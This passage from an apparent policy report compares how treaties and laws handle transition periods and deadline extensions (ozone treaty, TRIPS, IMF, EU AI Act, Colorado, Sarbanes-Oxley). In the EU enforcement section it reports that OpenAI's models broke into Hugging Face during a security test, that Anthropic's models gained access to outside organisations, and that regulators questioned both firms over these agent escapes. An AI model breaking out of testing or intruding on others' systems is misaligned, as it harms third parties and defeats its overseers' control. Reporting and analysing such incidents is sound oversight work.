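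The exemptions therefore lasted twenty-one years, from 2005 through 2025. A rich country was still using them ten years after poorer countries had to stop.

The argument about repeated extensions is only partly right here. One exemption did lead to another each year, but the exempted amounts fell by 97 percent in the first nine years, which is hard to explain if users were simply counting on leniency. Since every exemption expired and governments had to justify the next one to specialists, users had reason to expect a smaller allowance each time. TEAP warns that the decline may overstate the switch to alternatives, because some users drew on old stocks, and it suspects that about 1,000 tonnes of unreported stock remain.

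A much larger use of methyl bromide, for quarantine and for treating goods shortly before export, is exempt from the limits and continues without a deadline. TEAP (2025) put this use at about 10,000 tonnes and reported that it had risen by about a quarter in 2024, although alternatives exist. Critical uses, which members had to justify every year, have almost ended. By the outcomes used here, richer countries met their duty on critical uses late, while the open-ended exemption for quarantine and pre-shipment use is a lasting deferral.

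### Intellectual property in the poorest countries

The WTO's agreement on intellectual property, known as TRIPS, took effect in January 1995 and requires members to protect patents, copyright and trademarks. Article 66.1 excused the least-developed countries, as defined by the United Nations, from most of the agreement for its first eleven years. They still had to observe Articles 3, 4 and 5, which mainly forbid discrimination against foreign rights holders.

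| Decision | End of the period | Time added |
|---|---|---|
| Original agreement | 1 January 2006 | |
| November 2005 | 1 July 2013 | 7.5 years |
| June 2013 | 1 July 2021 | 8 years |
| June 2021 | 1 July 2034 | 13 years |

The latest deadline for the poorest countries to comply with TRIPS, the WTO's intellectual property agreement, is 28.5 years after the first. Each extension was longer than the one before, whereas Cambodia's extensions for clearing landmines became shorter each time. The 2013 decision covered 34 WTO members and left room for another extension, as Managing IP's *Poorest countries granted TRIPs extension* noted at the time.

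In 2002 the WTO separately excused the least-developed countries from protecting drug patents until 1 January 2016, and in 2015 it extended that exemption to 1 January 2033. The drug exemption is due to end eighteen months before the general one, and it makes little difference while the general one lasts.

Under Article 66.1 of TRIPS, the council of members that oversees the agreement "shall" grant an extension when a least-developed country makes a "duly motivated request". The council cannot refuse just because it would rather enforce the deadline, so a country that knows this has little reason to fear the deadline.

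The length of the exemption is still open to negotiation. In 2020 the least-developed countries asked to keep it for as long as they belonged to the group and for twelve years afterwards, according to Third World Network, an advocacy organisation. The Council for TRIPS's *Extension of the Transition Period Under Article 66.1* (2021) records the decision of 29 June 2021, which ends the exemption in 2034, or earlier for any country that leaves the group. Members reached this compromise two days before the old period expired, according to the European Commission's *Effects of the TRIPS Transition Period Extension on Myanmar* (2021). If they had not agreed, the duty would have applied by default, which presumably encouraged the countries that needed the extension to accept less than they wanted.

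The South Centre (2021), a research organisation of developing countries, regretted that the 2021 decision fell short of the request. The case for the extensions is strong. They exist because the countries are poor, and most still are. These countries will not have trained patent examiners or money for courts just because a deadline has passed. Strict protection would also send money mainly to foreign rights holders, since the poorest countries own few patents. EIFL, which works with libraries, welcomed the decision because it lets governments write generous copyright exceptions for education and research and avoid costly obligations.

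The incentive problem is also weaker here than in the worked example, where a company can put off hiring an auditor to save money, because no government keeps its people poor to avoid enforcing copyright. The more likely distortion affects countries that are about to leave the group. They lose the exemption on the day they leave, which gives them one more reason to delay leaving. The twelve extra years would have removed that reason but made the deferral much longer.

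Judging by its dates, the TRIPS exemption is a lasting deferral for any country that remains in the least-developed group, because members have renewed it three times and nothing in the text prevents a fourth renewal. A long delay is not necessarily a fault, but the exemption's weakness is that it requires no intermediate steps. In 2034 members will know which countries are still poor, but they will not be able to tell from the extension decisions alone which could have applied part of the agreement earlier.

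### Currency restrictions with no end date

The IMF's 1944 founding agreement has the loosest transition of the three. Article VIII forbids members to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions, such as buying imports, without the Fund's approval. Few countries could comply after the war, when many were short of dollars. Article XIV therefore let a member keep the restrictions it already had, and adapt them as circumstances changed, during a transitional period of no fixed length.

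A member had to withdraw its restrictions once it was satisfied that it could manage without them, so each member decided when it was ready. The Fund began operations in March 1947, and from 1952 any member that still had restrictions had to consult it every year. The only other regular pressure in the text was the Fund's power to tell a member, in exceptional circumstances, that the time had come to remove its restrictions.

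At the end of 1960, only about ten of the Fund's nearly seventy members had accepted the full duty, most of them in the Americas. The main Western European countries accepted it together in February 1961, just over two years after they had made their currencies convertible in practice. Many others stayed in the transition for decades, and in the early 1990s it still covered more than half of members, including states that had not existed in 1944. A large group then left it within a few years, including India in 1994 and China in 1996. Roughly one member in ten is still in the transition, and some of those keep the status without using it.

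The delay had no end date, but it ended for about nine in ten members, which is better than we would expect from the argument about extensions. But India, a member since the beginning, took almost half a century. Members seem to have given up the delay when open payments suited their economies, and the annual consultations may have helped mainly by keeping the subject under discussion.

An IMF member that has accepted Article VIII cannot return to the transition, and one that removes an old restriction cannot use Article XIV to bring it back. These rules stop countries from moving in and out of the transition, but they also give a cautious government a reason to wait until it is quite sure it is ready.

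### Comparing the three transitions

| | Montreal Protocol | TRIPS | IMF Article XIV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | Yes, with intermediate steps | One end date, replaced three times | None |
| Money for compliance | A dedicated fund | Technical help, but no dedicated fund | Loans to members in difficulty, with no fund for leaving the transition |
| Cost of staying out | Restricted trade in the controlled chemicals | No WTO membership | No access to IMF loans |
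| Test for leaving the group | None, but the extra time for each chemical runs out | Leaving the UN list | The member's own judgement |

All three put countries that stayed outside at a disadvantage, so that disadvantage cannot explain why only one of them kept to its dates. It gets countries to join, but a member that uses the longer period still enjoys the benefits of membership, and the threat of exclusion does little to end the delay unless someone is prepared to carry it out.

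A test for removing countries from the group given more time matters less than one might expect. The ozone treaty admits countries to this group based on their consumption before 1999 and has no clause that removes them when they grow richer. The group with the latest HFC dates includes Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which are rich. This is unfair to some countries outside the group, but it does not prolong the delay indefinitely, because each schedule has its own end date. TRIPS does have a test for leaving, set by the United Nations, but only eight countries had left the list of least developed countries by the end of 2024.

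The ozone treaty differs from the other two most clearly in its intermediate steps and funding. Three cases are too few to prove that these features explain the different outcomes, especially since the duties were so unlike. A country can finish replacing a refrigerant with equipment and training, but it may have good economic reasons to postpone patent protection or open payments even if someone else pays the administrative costs.

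### Less prepared AI developers and states

The Seoul commitments set one deadline for every company, whatever its size or country. A later agreement could give more time to small developers, new companies or states with little technical expertise, much as some laws have lighter rules for small companies.

A company's nationality would be a poor basis for deciding whether it gets a longer transition period. G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute are both based in Abu Dhabi, but according to METR, only G42 published a safety framework. Abu Dhabi is wealthy, so local poverty probably doesn't explain why the institute published none.

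The comparison fits states better. A government that promises to test AI models but has no specialists, computers or access to the models is like a developing country that had promised to give up CFCs but couldn't afford new equipment. Both can become ready with outside help, and a fund could pay for training and shared testing facilities. If no developer of advanced AI works in the country, a delay of a few years there adds little danger, just as a country that used few CFCs did little damage to the ozone layer.

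The comparison fails for developers because the risks arise differently. Damage to the ozone layer depends on the total amount released, so a low cap per person limited the harm from each small user. The danger from an AI model depends on what the model can do and how well its developer controls it. A small company with a powerful model and no safety staff may be more dangerous than a large one with both. In that case, the company's lack of preparation is a reason to hold the model back rather than to extend the deadline for testing it.

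Ten years made sense for replacing refrigerators and factories, but it would be too long for AI developers, who may release several generations of models in that time. A developer can also stop being a minor company after a single successful training run, whereas countries usually take decades to leave the UN list. Any favoured group of developers would therefore need frequent checks that its members still qualified.

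The cap is the part of the ozone treaty most worth copying. An agreement could give a developer extra time only while its models stayed below a stated level of capability, and require it to meet the full duties before releasing anything above that level. But someone has to test a model to know what it can do, and testing may be the very duty the developer wants to postpone. The computing power used in training is a rough substitute that the developer knows in advance, although a small model can sometimes do what only a large one could do before. A short, standard test paid for by a common fund would be more reliable, and the developer would have little excuse to refuse it.

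## Duties that apply before they are enforced, and exemptions for existing AI models

The European Union's AI Act gives developers of new general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, one year before their duties are enforced, and it exempts models already on the market until August 2027.

| | On the EU market before 2 August 2025 | Released later |
|---|---|---|
| Duties begin | 2 August 2027 | On release |
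| Penalties possible from | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2026 |

A developer could abuse a non-enforcement period by releasing new models without the required safety work, and could abuse an exemption for existing models by keeping an old model on sale longer than it otherwise would.

### A voluntary code and a promise of leniency

Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. The act states these duties broadly, so independent experts drafted a Code of Practice that explains how to meet them. Signing the code is voluntary. Signatories can use it to show that they comply with the law, while other providers must show this in another way.

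The code's safety chapter has largely the same content as the Seoul commitments, but a regulator reads the companies' reports. According to *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the law firm Jones Day, a company must adopt a safety framework and report on a model's risks before releasing it. It must also notify the Commission's AI Office of a serious incident within two to fifteen days.

The code was due in May 2025 but came out on 10 July, 23 days before the duties began. *EU waiting for companies to sign delayed AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that providers had complained that they lacked time and asked for a grace period. The heads of more than 40 European companies, including the French developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The Commission kept the start date and offered leniency to companies that signed.

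In its answers to potential signatories, the European Commission (2025) acknowledged that some measures, such as those for cybersecurity, would take time. If a signatory did not implement everything immediately, the AI Office would "not necessarily" regard this as a breach of the code. It would treat the signatory as acting in good faith and help it comply.

ICAEW, an accountants' professional body, reported a firmer version of the promise, without the words "not necessarily". In that version, the AI Office would not consider late signatories in breach or reproach them for violations, but would enforce the duties in full from 2 August 2026. The softer wording is the better promise for a regulator to make because it leaves the AI Office free to object if a company signs and then does nothing.

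*What a grace period for AI companies means under the EU code* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that the Commission first denied that a grace period existed, although internal documents and private meetings confirmed that there was one, as an incentive to sign. The Commission publicly acknowledged the arrangement in July. Bertuzzi suggests that the leniency might have helped persuade OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral to sign.

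That is hard to confirm, because signatories also got other benefits. The Commission promised to focus on whether they followed the code, and warned that other companies might receive more requests for information and for access to their models. The leniency mattered less than it seemed, since the AI Office could not fine any company, signatory or not, before August 2026. It mainly assured signatories that early shortcomings would not count against them. Jones Day notes that private parties could still sue over a breach during the year.

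### Who signed and who stayed

About 26 companies had signed the code by 1 August 2025, according to Kroet (2025). They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter and accused the rest of the code of "overreach". Meta refused to sign any of it, complaining that the code set Europe "down the wrong path", and no Chinese company was on the list, TechInformed reported.

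A company may withdraw its signature at any time, so it could have signed for the lenient year and left before enforcement began. The large developers did not do this. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, in a copy from September 2026, lists 21 full signatories, including all seven named above, and still lists xAI as a signatory to the safety chapter. At least two small companies from the August 2025 list (European Commission, 2025), Re-AuditIA and Virtuo Turing, are missing. They may have withdrawn, or the Commission may have removed companies that provide no general-purpose model.

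However, staying on the list is weak evidence of compliance, because leaving just before the enforcement date would have drawn attention to a company without changing its legal duties.

### What companies published in the first year

Outsiders can see little of what signatories did in the first year, because the code requires them to send most safety documents to the AI Office. They must publish summaries only where this helps to assess or reduce severe risks. Mistral, for example, could have given the AI Office a complete framework and followed the code while still breaking its Seoul promise to publish one.

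The summary of training content is easier to check because the law requires companies to make it public. A year after this duty began, more than 30 companies had neither published a detailed summary nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The number without a summary may be higher, because this count excludes companies that had not published one but were talking to the AI Office. But a company whose models were all on sale before August 2025 did not yet have to publish a summary.

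If the argument about repeated extensions is right, companies will meet light duties on time and put off expensive ones. These companies may still fit that pattern, even though a summary takes little work to write. Publishing one can help authors and publishers find out whether a developer used their work, which may lead to lawsuits, so it could cost much more than writing it.

### What the Commission did when its powers began

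The Commission used its new powers within weeks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026, 22 days after the enforcement date, while Mondaq dates them to 29 August. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, describes supervision before then as "very cooperative".

The AI Office asked the companies without summaries to supply them and to explain how they comply with copyright law. It separately asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, testing by outside experts and monitoring after release. A company that ignores such a request, or gives a misleading answer, risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover.

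In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that during a security test its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where programmers share AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained access to three outside organisations, according to AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). The Commission wrote to both signatories in October with more specific questions, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*.

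ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details in early November. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told reporters that both companies had reported incidents as the act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. This limits how much a regulator can rely on companies' reports, even when companies file them.

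By December, Bloomberg's unnamed sources expected the Commission to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the EU's AI Act covers models that escape during testing, since the act has exemptions for research. Four members of the European Parliament think there is a gap. The Commission disagrees. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier argued in The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* that the Commission can act from the testing phase if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market.

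The timing could also matter, because the companies disclosed these incidents in July 2026, when the duties applied but the Commission could not yet enforce them. If the Commission can now penalise breaches from that period, the delay only postponed the penalties; otherwise, it worked as an amnesty for any breach that began and ended within the year. This makes little difference for a missing document, because the breach continues until the company publishes it, but a large one for a failure to assess a model before release, which a company cannot correct afterwards.

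The enforcement date did not change, although some companies had asked for more time and many were still unprepared. It probably helped that the date was written into the act, so the enforcement powers would begin without a decision by the Commission unless legislators changed the law. Legislators amended the act in July 2026 to postpone other duties, but they did not postpone this date.

The Commission still has to decide whether to open a case and when to finish it, so the argument about repeated extensions still applies here. Most of the leading developers are American, and President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, so a fine could also harm the Commission. The AI Office has about 125 staff. If it sends questions for years without reaching any decision, the non-enforcement period will have continued in practice.

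### South Korea's delay has no fixed end

South Korea also delayed penalties until after its duties took effect. Its AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires companies to tell users when a product relies on generative AI, and requires developers of very large models to manage safety risks. The science ministry announced that it would impose no fines for at least a year, until 22 January 2027 at the earliest.

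This delay is easier to prolong than the European one because the Korean ministry set it as a matter of policy and gave it a minimum length ("at least") but no maximum. If the ministry does nothing in January 2027, the leniency can continue without anyone having to announce or justify an extension.

The Korean delay probably matters less to large developers, because the maximum fine is only 30 million won, about $20,000. Complying with a new law can easily cost a large developer more than that, so the fine would give it little reason to hurry even if the ministry enforced it from the first day. Its reputation, or a ministry order to correct a breach, is likely to matter more. Under European law, a fine of 3 percent of turnover could run to billions of euros for the largest companies, which gives them a reason to care about the exact date enforcement begins.

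### Models already on the market

The European exemption for existing general-purpose models lasts two years, which is longer than many models stay on sale. These eight models were all available before 2 August 2025.

| Model | Developer | Released | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | March 2024 | Retired January 2026 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Google | May 2024 | Retired September 2025 |
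| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | June 2024 | Retired October 2025 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | February 2025 | Retired February 2026 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | May 2024 | Left ChatGPT in February 2026, then still sold to developers |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | April 2025 | Left ChatGPT in February 2026, then still sold to developers |
| Llama 3.1 | Meta | July 2024 | Anyone can download it |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | Anyone can download it |

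The four retired models lasted 12 to 22 months. All of them left general sale at least 17 months before the exemption ends, although Anthropic kept Claude 3 Opus available to paying users of its own app. Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1 will almost certainly still be in use in August 2027, because people who have downloaded a model can keep running it. The two OpenAI models may or may not last that long. So two to four of the eight models are likely to be in wide use when the duties begin.

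If a developer retires a model before August 2027, the duties never apply to it, so the temporary exemption is permanent in practice. Under the outcome categories used in this report, this is lasting deferral. The harm is limited, because a model that has left the market poses little further risk. Copyright holders lose more, since they may still want to know whether a developer used their work to train a model it no longer sells.

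The EU gave a shorter exemption to companies with generative AI systems already on the market in August 2026. They had until 2 December 2026 to mark their systems' output as artificial (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). Most products last longer than four months, so most of these systems still had to comply.

Developers cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. According to Meta, training the largest version of Llama 3.1 took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, and under the AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ is presumed to pose systemic risk. Meta will therefore take on duties for this model in August 2027, three years after its release. It can still write the required documents, but it cannot control how people have modified their copies.

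It is also unclear when an updated model counts as a new one. Jones Day could not tell whether a new version of a model from before August 2025 would face penalties from 2026 or from 2027. In a conversation published by Tech Policy Press, Bertuzzi asked whether a significant enough change would create a new model. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a model's life as starting with its main training run and including the provider's later work on it. A developer could therefore argue that a much improved version of an exempt model is also exempt.

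### Measuring a grace period in capability

A year's delay means more in a field that changes quickly. One way to measure this is the time horizon used by METR, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes about half the time. If this length doubles every d months, a grace period of t months multiplies it by

2^(t/d)

A quantity that doubles every four months grows by a factor of 8 in twelve months and a factor of 64 in twenty-four.

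Estimates of the doubling time vary, and small differences become large over two years. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, put it at 89 days since 2024, compared with about seven months since 2019. The UK AI Security Institute estimated 4.2 months in May 2026, using a stricter horizon at which models succeed 80 percent of the time, and Anthropic estimated roughly four months in June.

| Doubling time | Growth in 12 months | Growth in 24 months |
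|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 17 times | 295 times |
| 4 months | 8 times | 64 times |
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 11 times |

The actual growth during the European non-enforcement year is hard to establish. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the duties began, and METR measured its horizon at 214 minutes. An eightfold increase would bring that to about 28 hours by August 2026, but METR warned in May 2026 that its tasks cannot reliably measure anything above 16 hours. METR's March 2026 evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview gave a horizon of "at least 16 hours", which is at least 4.5 times the figure for GPT-5 in about seven months. That growth fits a doubling time of four months or less, but METR also corrected its method in March, which lowered some recent values by up to a fifth. These tests cannot confirm the factor of 8, and the factor of 64 is a projection.

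METR's tasks mostly involve software, and a model with a time horizon eight times as long is not eight times as likely to cause a disaster. The calculation is most useful for comparing deadlines, because it shows how much the models at the end of a grace period may differ from the ones its drafters had in mind.

The growth in AI capabilities has opposite effects under the EU's two arrangements. Companies kept releasing new models during the non-enforcement period, so the most capable ones came out towards the end of the year, when there were still no penalties. An exempt old model stays roughly the same while others overtake it. If task length keeps doubling every four months, the best model of August 2027 will manage tasks 64 times as long as the best model of August 2025 can. Twelve months without penalties for new models may therefore carry more risk than twenty-four months without duties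 for old ones.

This depends on the old model staying much the same. If developers can keep improving an exempt model without losing the exemption, its capability may also grow during the delay. A regulator could prevent this by ending the exemption once an updated version performs clearly better on a standard set of tests.

### Old power plants and old models

American air pollution law is the best-known example of an exemption that kept old equipment in use. Under the Clean Air Act of 1970, new coal-fired power plants had to meet strict national emission standards, while most existing plants did not. Many people expected the old plants to close within a few decades, but the exemption made them more valuable, because replacing one meant also paying for pollution controls.

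Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue (1993), in *Differential Environmental Regulation*, tested this on 44 private electricity companies between 1969 and 1983. They estimated that the stricter rules for new plants raised the average age of the companies' equipment by a little over three years. The exemption therefore seems to have delayed replacement, as critics feared, but they did not find that this ageing significantly increased emissions. Many exempt plants still had decades of operation ahead of them when the data end.

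An exempt plant could lose its exemption if its owner modified it in a way that raised emissions, but routine maintenance did not count. Owners and regulators argued for years about what counted as routine maintenance, and in 1999 the government began suing companies over work it considered major modifications. Bushnell and Wolfram (2012), in *Enforcement of Vintage Differentiated Regulations*, found that investment then fell at the plants most exposed to this risk, with no clear change in emissions. A rule that ends an exemption after a major change can thus discourage owners from improving what they have, without making them replace it.

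AI developers have much less reason to keep old models than power companies have to keep old coal plants. A coal plant can run for fifty years, and pollution controls can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A developer that kept an old model to avoid writing documents would save far less, lose customers to rivals with better models, and tie up chips that could run a newer one. Bertuzzi doubts that product teams at large technology companies care about the grace period. He expects them to release their products anyway and leave the legal problems to the legal team.

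The retirement dates support him. Anthropic and Google withdrew their models long before the exemption ran out, which suggests it was worth little to them. But customers can keep an exempt model available for reasons unrelated to European law. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back to ChatGPT in August 2025, shortly after removing it, because users protested.

The power plants are a closer parallel to the products that companies and governments build with AI, such as software for screening job applicants or assessing borrowers. The act classes many of these systems as high-risk. A system already on the market when the rules for it take effect, now scheduled for December 2027 or August 2028, generally stays exempt until someone significantly changes its design. For private buyers, this exemption has no end date. An employer may use the same recruitment system for many years, and its supplier will have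 a reason to avoid any change large enough to end the exemption, even one that would make the system safer. The supplier of a new competing product will have to pay the full cost of complying, much as the builder of a new power plant did.

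## Deadlines postponed by changing the law

The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The AI Act gave nobody the power to grant more time, so the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, amended the act to change the dates. The amendment came into force six days before the deadline.

When lawmakers postpone a statute's deadline, companies do not have to apply for the extra time or show what they did with the time they already had. Cambodia, by contrast, had to explain its progress before treaty members gave it more time to clear its landmines. Lawmakers can also change what the statute requires when they move the deadline.

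Statutes are useful evidence about voluntary commitments because their deadlines should be harder to change. A legislature has to vote in public, while a company can rewrite its own promise whenever it likes. If legally enforceable deadlines are still postponed, voluntary ones should be even easier to postpone. This inference is not certain, since binding duties cost companies more and attract more lobbying, and a voluntary deadline may survive because nobody thinks it is worth opposing.

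### Europe's high-risk rules

The AI Act divides high-risk systems into two groups. The first is stand-alone systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The second is systems built into products that other EU laws already regulate, such as lifts, toys and medical devices.

| | Original date | Commission's proposal | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems | 2 August 2026 | Six months after standards are ready, by 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
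| Systems in products | 2 August 2027 | Twelve months after standards are ready, by 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |

The Commission published its proposal on 19 November 2025. Under it, the Commission would have started the countdown to the deadlines by confirming that standards or other compliance tools were ready, according to Niestadt (2026) in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament. The Council and the Parliament preferred fixed dates. Members of the Parliament wanted predictability and legal certainty, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

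| Vote in the European Parliament, 2026 | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committees, 18 March | 101 | 9 | 8 |
| Full Parliament, 26 March | 569 | 45 | 23 |
| Committees, on the agreed text, 2 June | 93 | 4 | 15 |
| Full Parliament, on the agreed text, 16 June | 423 | 57 | 174 |

Support in the full Parliament fell from 89 percent in March to 65 percent in June, almost entirely because of abstentions. The agreed text also changed several other rules, so the abstentions may have had little to do with the postponed deadlines. The Council approved the text on 29 June. The March figures come from Niestadt and the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026), and the June figures come from Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on digital omnibus gets green light* and *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*.

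### The case for the delay and the case against

The opening recitals of European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) give the official reasons for the postponement. The technical standards providers needed for compliance were late, and so were the national authorities meant to supervise providers. The legislators concluded that the added costs of keeping the August date would outweigh the benefits.

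In *AI omnibus* (2026), the technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE warned of a "compliance cliff" caused by missing standards and guidance. It asked the legislators to agree on the delay first, under an accelerated procedure, and then consider improvements to the act itself. The Commission estimated that the later dates would save businesses €68 million to €204 million in administrative costs. It did not carry out a separate impact assessment, because it considered the amendments technical.

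In July 2025, before there was a proposal, 43 associations asked the Commission not to delay or reopen the act, as Agence Europe's *EDRi, BEUC and over 40 associations urge European Commission not to simplify* reported. In *Digital Omnibus Simplification Must Not Be Tool for Deregulation* (2025), the civil liberties group Liberties urged the Commission to reject outright the calls to "stop the clock". BEUC, the European consumer organisation, made an argument about incentives in *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), saying that the changes would undermine the work that responsible businesses had already done to comply. A company that had documented and tested its recruitment software by August 2026 would have borne costs that an unprepared competitor avoided.

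The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor accepted that some of the reasons for delay might be partly objective, according to a text published by ANSPDCP, Romania's data protection authority. But EDPB and EDPS (2026) asked the legislators to keep any delay short and to consider keeping the original date for some duties, such as transparency.

That request concerns the weakest part of the supporters' case. Although a provider cannot get a certificate from an assessment body that does not exist yet, it does not need a European standard to keep records, make someone responsible for quality or arrange for a person to oversee the system. The amendment postponed these duties too.

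The opponents' argument about incentives also applies to the months before the amendment became law. In the worked example, a company stops preparing once it puts the chance of an extension above 60 percent. After the Parliament's vote of 569 to 45 in March, few companies can have put the chance below that. The duties would still have applied if the two institutions had failed to agree by 2 August, but this prospect mainly put pressure on the legislators. DIGITALEUROPE complained that the time pressure was distorting the legislators' debate.

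### What kept its date, and what else changed

Most of the act's other dates stayed the same. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* (2026) notes that the amendment did not suspend the bans on certain practices or the duties on general-purpose models, and that the transparency duties still began on 2 August 2026. Older generative systems got four months to start marking their output; the Commission had proposed six months and the Parliament's committees three. National authorities got an extra year, until August 2027, to set up "sandboxes" in which companies can test AI under supervision, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement carried by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS).

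The postponement did not cover the duties on general-purpose models, which supports the official explanation. Large companies had also asked for a pause on those duties, so lobbying alone would probably have delayed them too.

The legislators also changed the act's substance. The original act required companies to ensure that their staff had a sufficient understanding of AI. Companies must now take measures to support that understanding, but need not guarantee any particular level. The act no longer applies directly to machinery, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028. In *AI Omnibus risks creating dangerous regulatory loopholes and weakening consumer protection* (2026), BEUC regretted the treatment of machinery but welcomed the decision to keep toys and medical devices in the act.

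The postponement also widens the exemption for high-risk systems already on the market, which lasts until their design changes significantly. The amendment clarifies that a supplier that has lawfully sold even one unit before the date can go on selling the same type afterwards without meeting the new requirements. Every stand-alone system first sold between August 2026 and December 2027 therefore gains an exemption it would not have had under the old date. BEUC's *Next steps AI Omnibus* (2026) opposed both the delay and the wider exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030, regardless of their age, because the amendment did not move that deadline.

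### Whether the new dates will hold

The new dates are fixed in that they do not depend on standards or a Commission decision. They are not final dates as defined earlier, because the amendment does not prevent legislators from passing another one. Its only statement about avoiding further delays is that the Commission should have standards and guidance ready in time.

A fixed date still gives companies better incentives than the Commission's original proposal. Under that proposal, slow work on standards would have postponed the duties automatically, up to the latest date. Company experts help write European standards, so some of the people influencing the pace would have worked for employers that gained from delay. With a fixed date, companies that want to know how to comply have a reason to help finish the standards quickly. However, they might also expect late standards to bring another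 postponement, as happened in 2026.

A recent postponement in Europe led to weaker duties. The EU used a "stop the clock" law to delay corporate duties on sustainability reporting and due diligence, according to the legal news service Out-Law. The Council later approved reforms that diluted those duties, Stone reported in *Omnibus Package* for BusinessGreen. Companies that had waited were better off than those that had prepared for the original rules.

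### Colorado's act never took effect

In 2024, Colorado became the first US state to pass a comprehensive law on AI. The law required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and asked the legislature to revisit it before it took effect.

| Decision | Date the law would take effect | What changed |
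|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 1 February 2026 | Original act |
| 28 August 2025 | 30 June 2026 | The date only |
| 14 May 2026 | 1 January 2027 | The date and most of the main duties |

Colorado lawmakers could not agree on amendments in their regular session of 2025 or in a special session that August, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado rewrites its landmark AI law* (2026). They agreed only to postpone the law. Akin's *Colorado Postpones Implementation of Colorado AI Act, SB 24-205* (2025) reports that Polis was worried about high costs for businesses and for state and local government. HR Dive quoted lawyers who saw the delay as another chance to amend the law. The delay was meant to give lawmakers time to negotiate, and companies had good reason to wait for the outcome.

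In May 2026 Colorado's legislature replaced the state's AI Act. The new law has no duty of care and does not require risk management programmes or impact assessments, as IAPP's *Amendments move Colorado AI Act's focus from risk to transparency* explains. Companies must still keep records and tell people when automated tools materially influence important decisions about them. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

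Colorado replaced its 2024 AI act 47 days before it was due to begin, so the act never took effect, as Morrison Foerster's *Colorado Hits Reset* (2026) points out. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, describes a repeal of significant portions of the act and a further delay. The replacement dropped the duty of care and the impact assessments, so these count as a lasting deferral. The transparency duties count as "still extended" because their start date is now eleven months later than the original one.

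A lawsuit by xAI could delay even the January 2027 date, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). LawFuel, a legal news site, adds that enforcement depends on rules from the attorney general, whose work on them was subject to a court stay.

Laws aimed at developers of the most advanced models have a better record of starting on time so far. California's act, which prompted xAI to revise its safety framework, took effect on schedule in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which also requires large developers to publish their safety protocols, first applies on 1 January 2027. Both laws mainly require companies to disclose their practices, a light duty that gives them less reason to fight for a delay.

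### Auditors for smaller American companies

American financial law provides the closest precedent for a duty to hire outside auditors, such as the one in the 2026 White House accord. After accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. Section 404 covers internal controls, the checks a company uses to keep errors and fraud out of its accounts. Section 404(a) requires managers to report on whether these controls work, and Section 404(b) requires an independent auditor to attest to the managers' assessment.

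The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, set the starting dates. It gave more time to companies whose "public float", the value of the shares held by outside investors, was below $75 million. These smaller companies had received six delays by October 2009, according to Mondaq's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act Section 404(b)*.

| Decision | Auditor's report due for financial years ending from | Main reason |
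|---|---|---|
| June 2003 | 15 April 2005 | Original date |
| February 2004 | 15 July 2005 | More time to prepare, with the auditing standard still unfinished |
| March 2005 | 15 July 2006 | Experts were writing guidance for smaller companies |
| September 2005 | 15 July 2007 | The guidance and an advisory committee's work were not complete |
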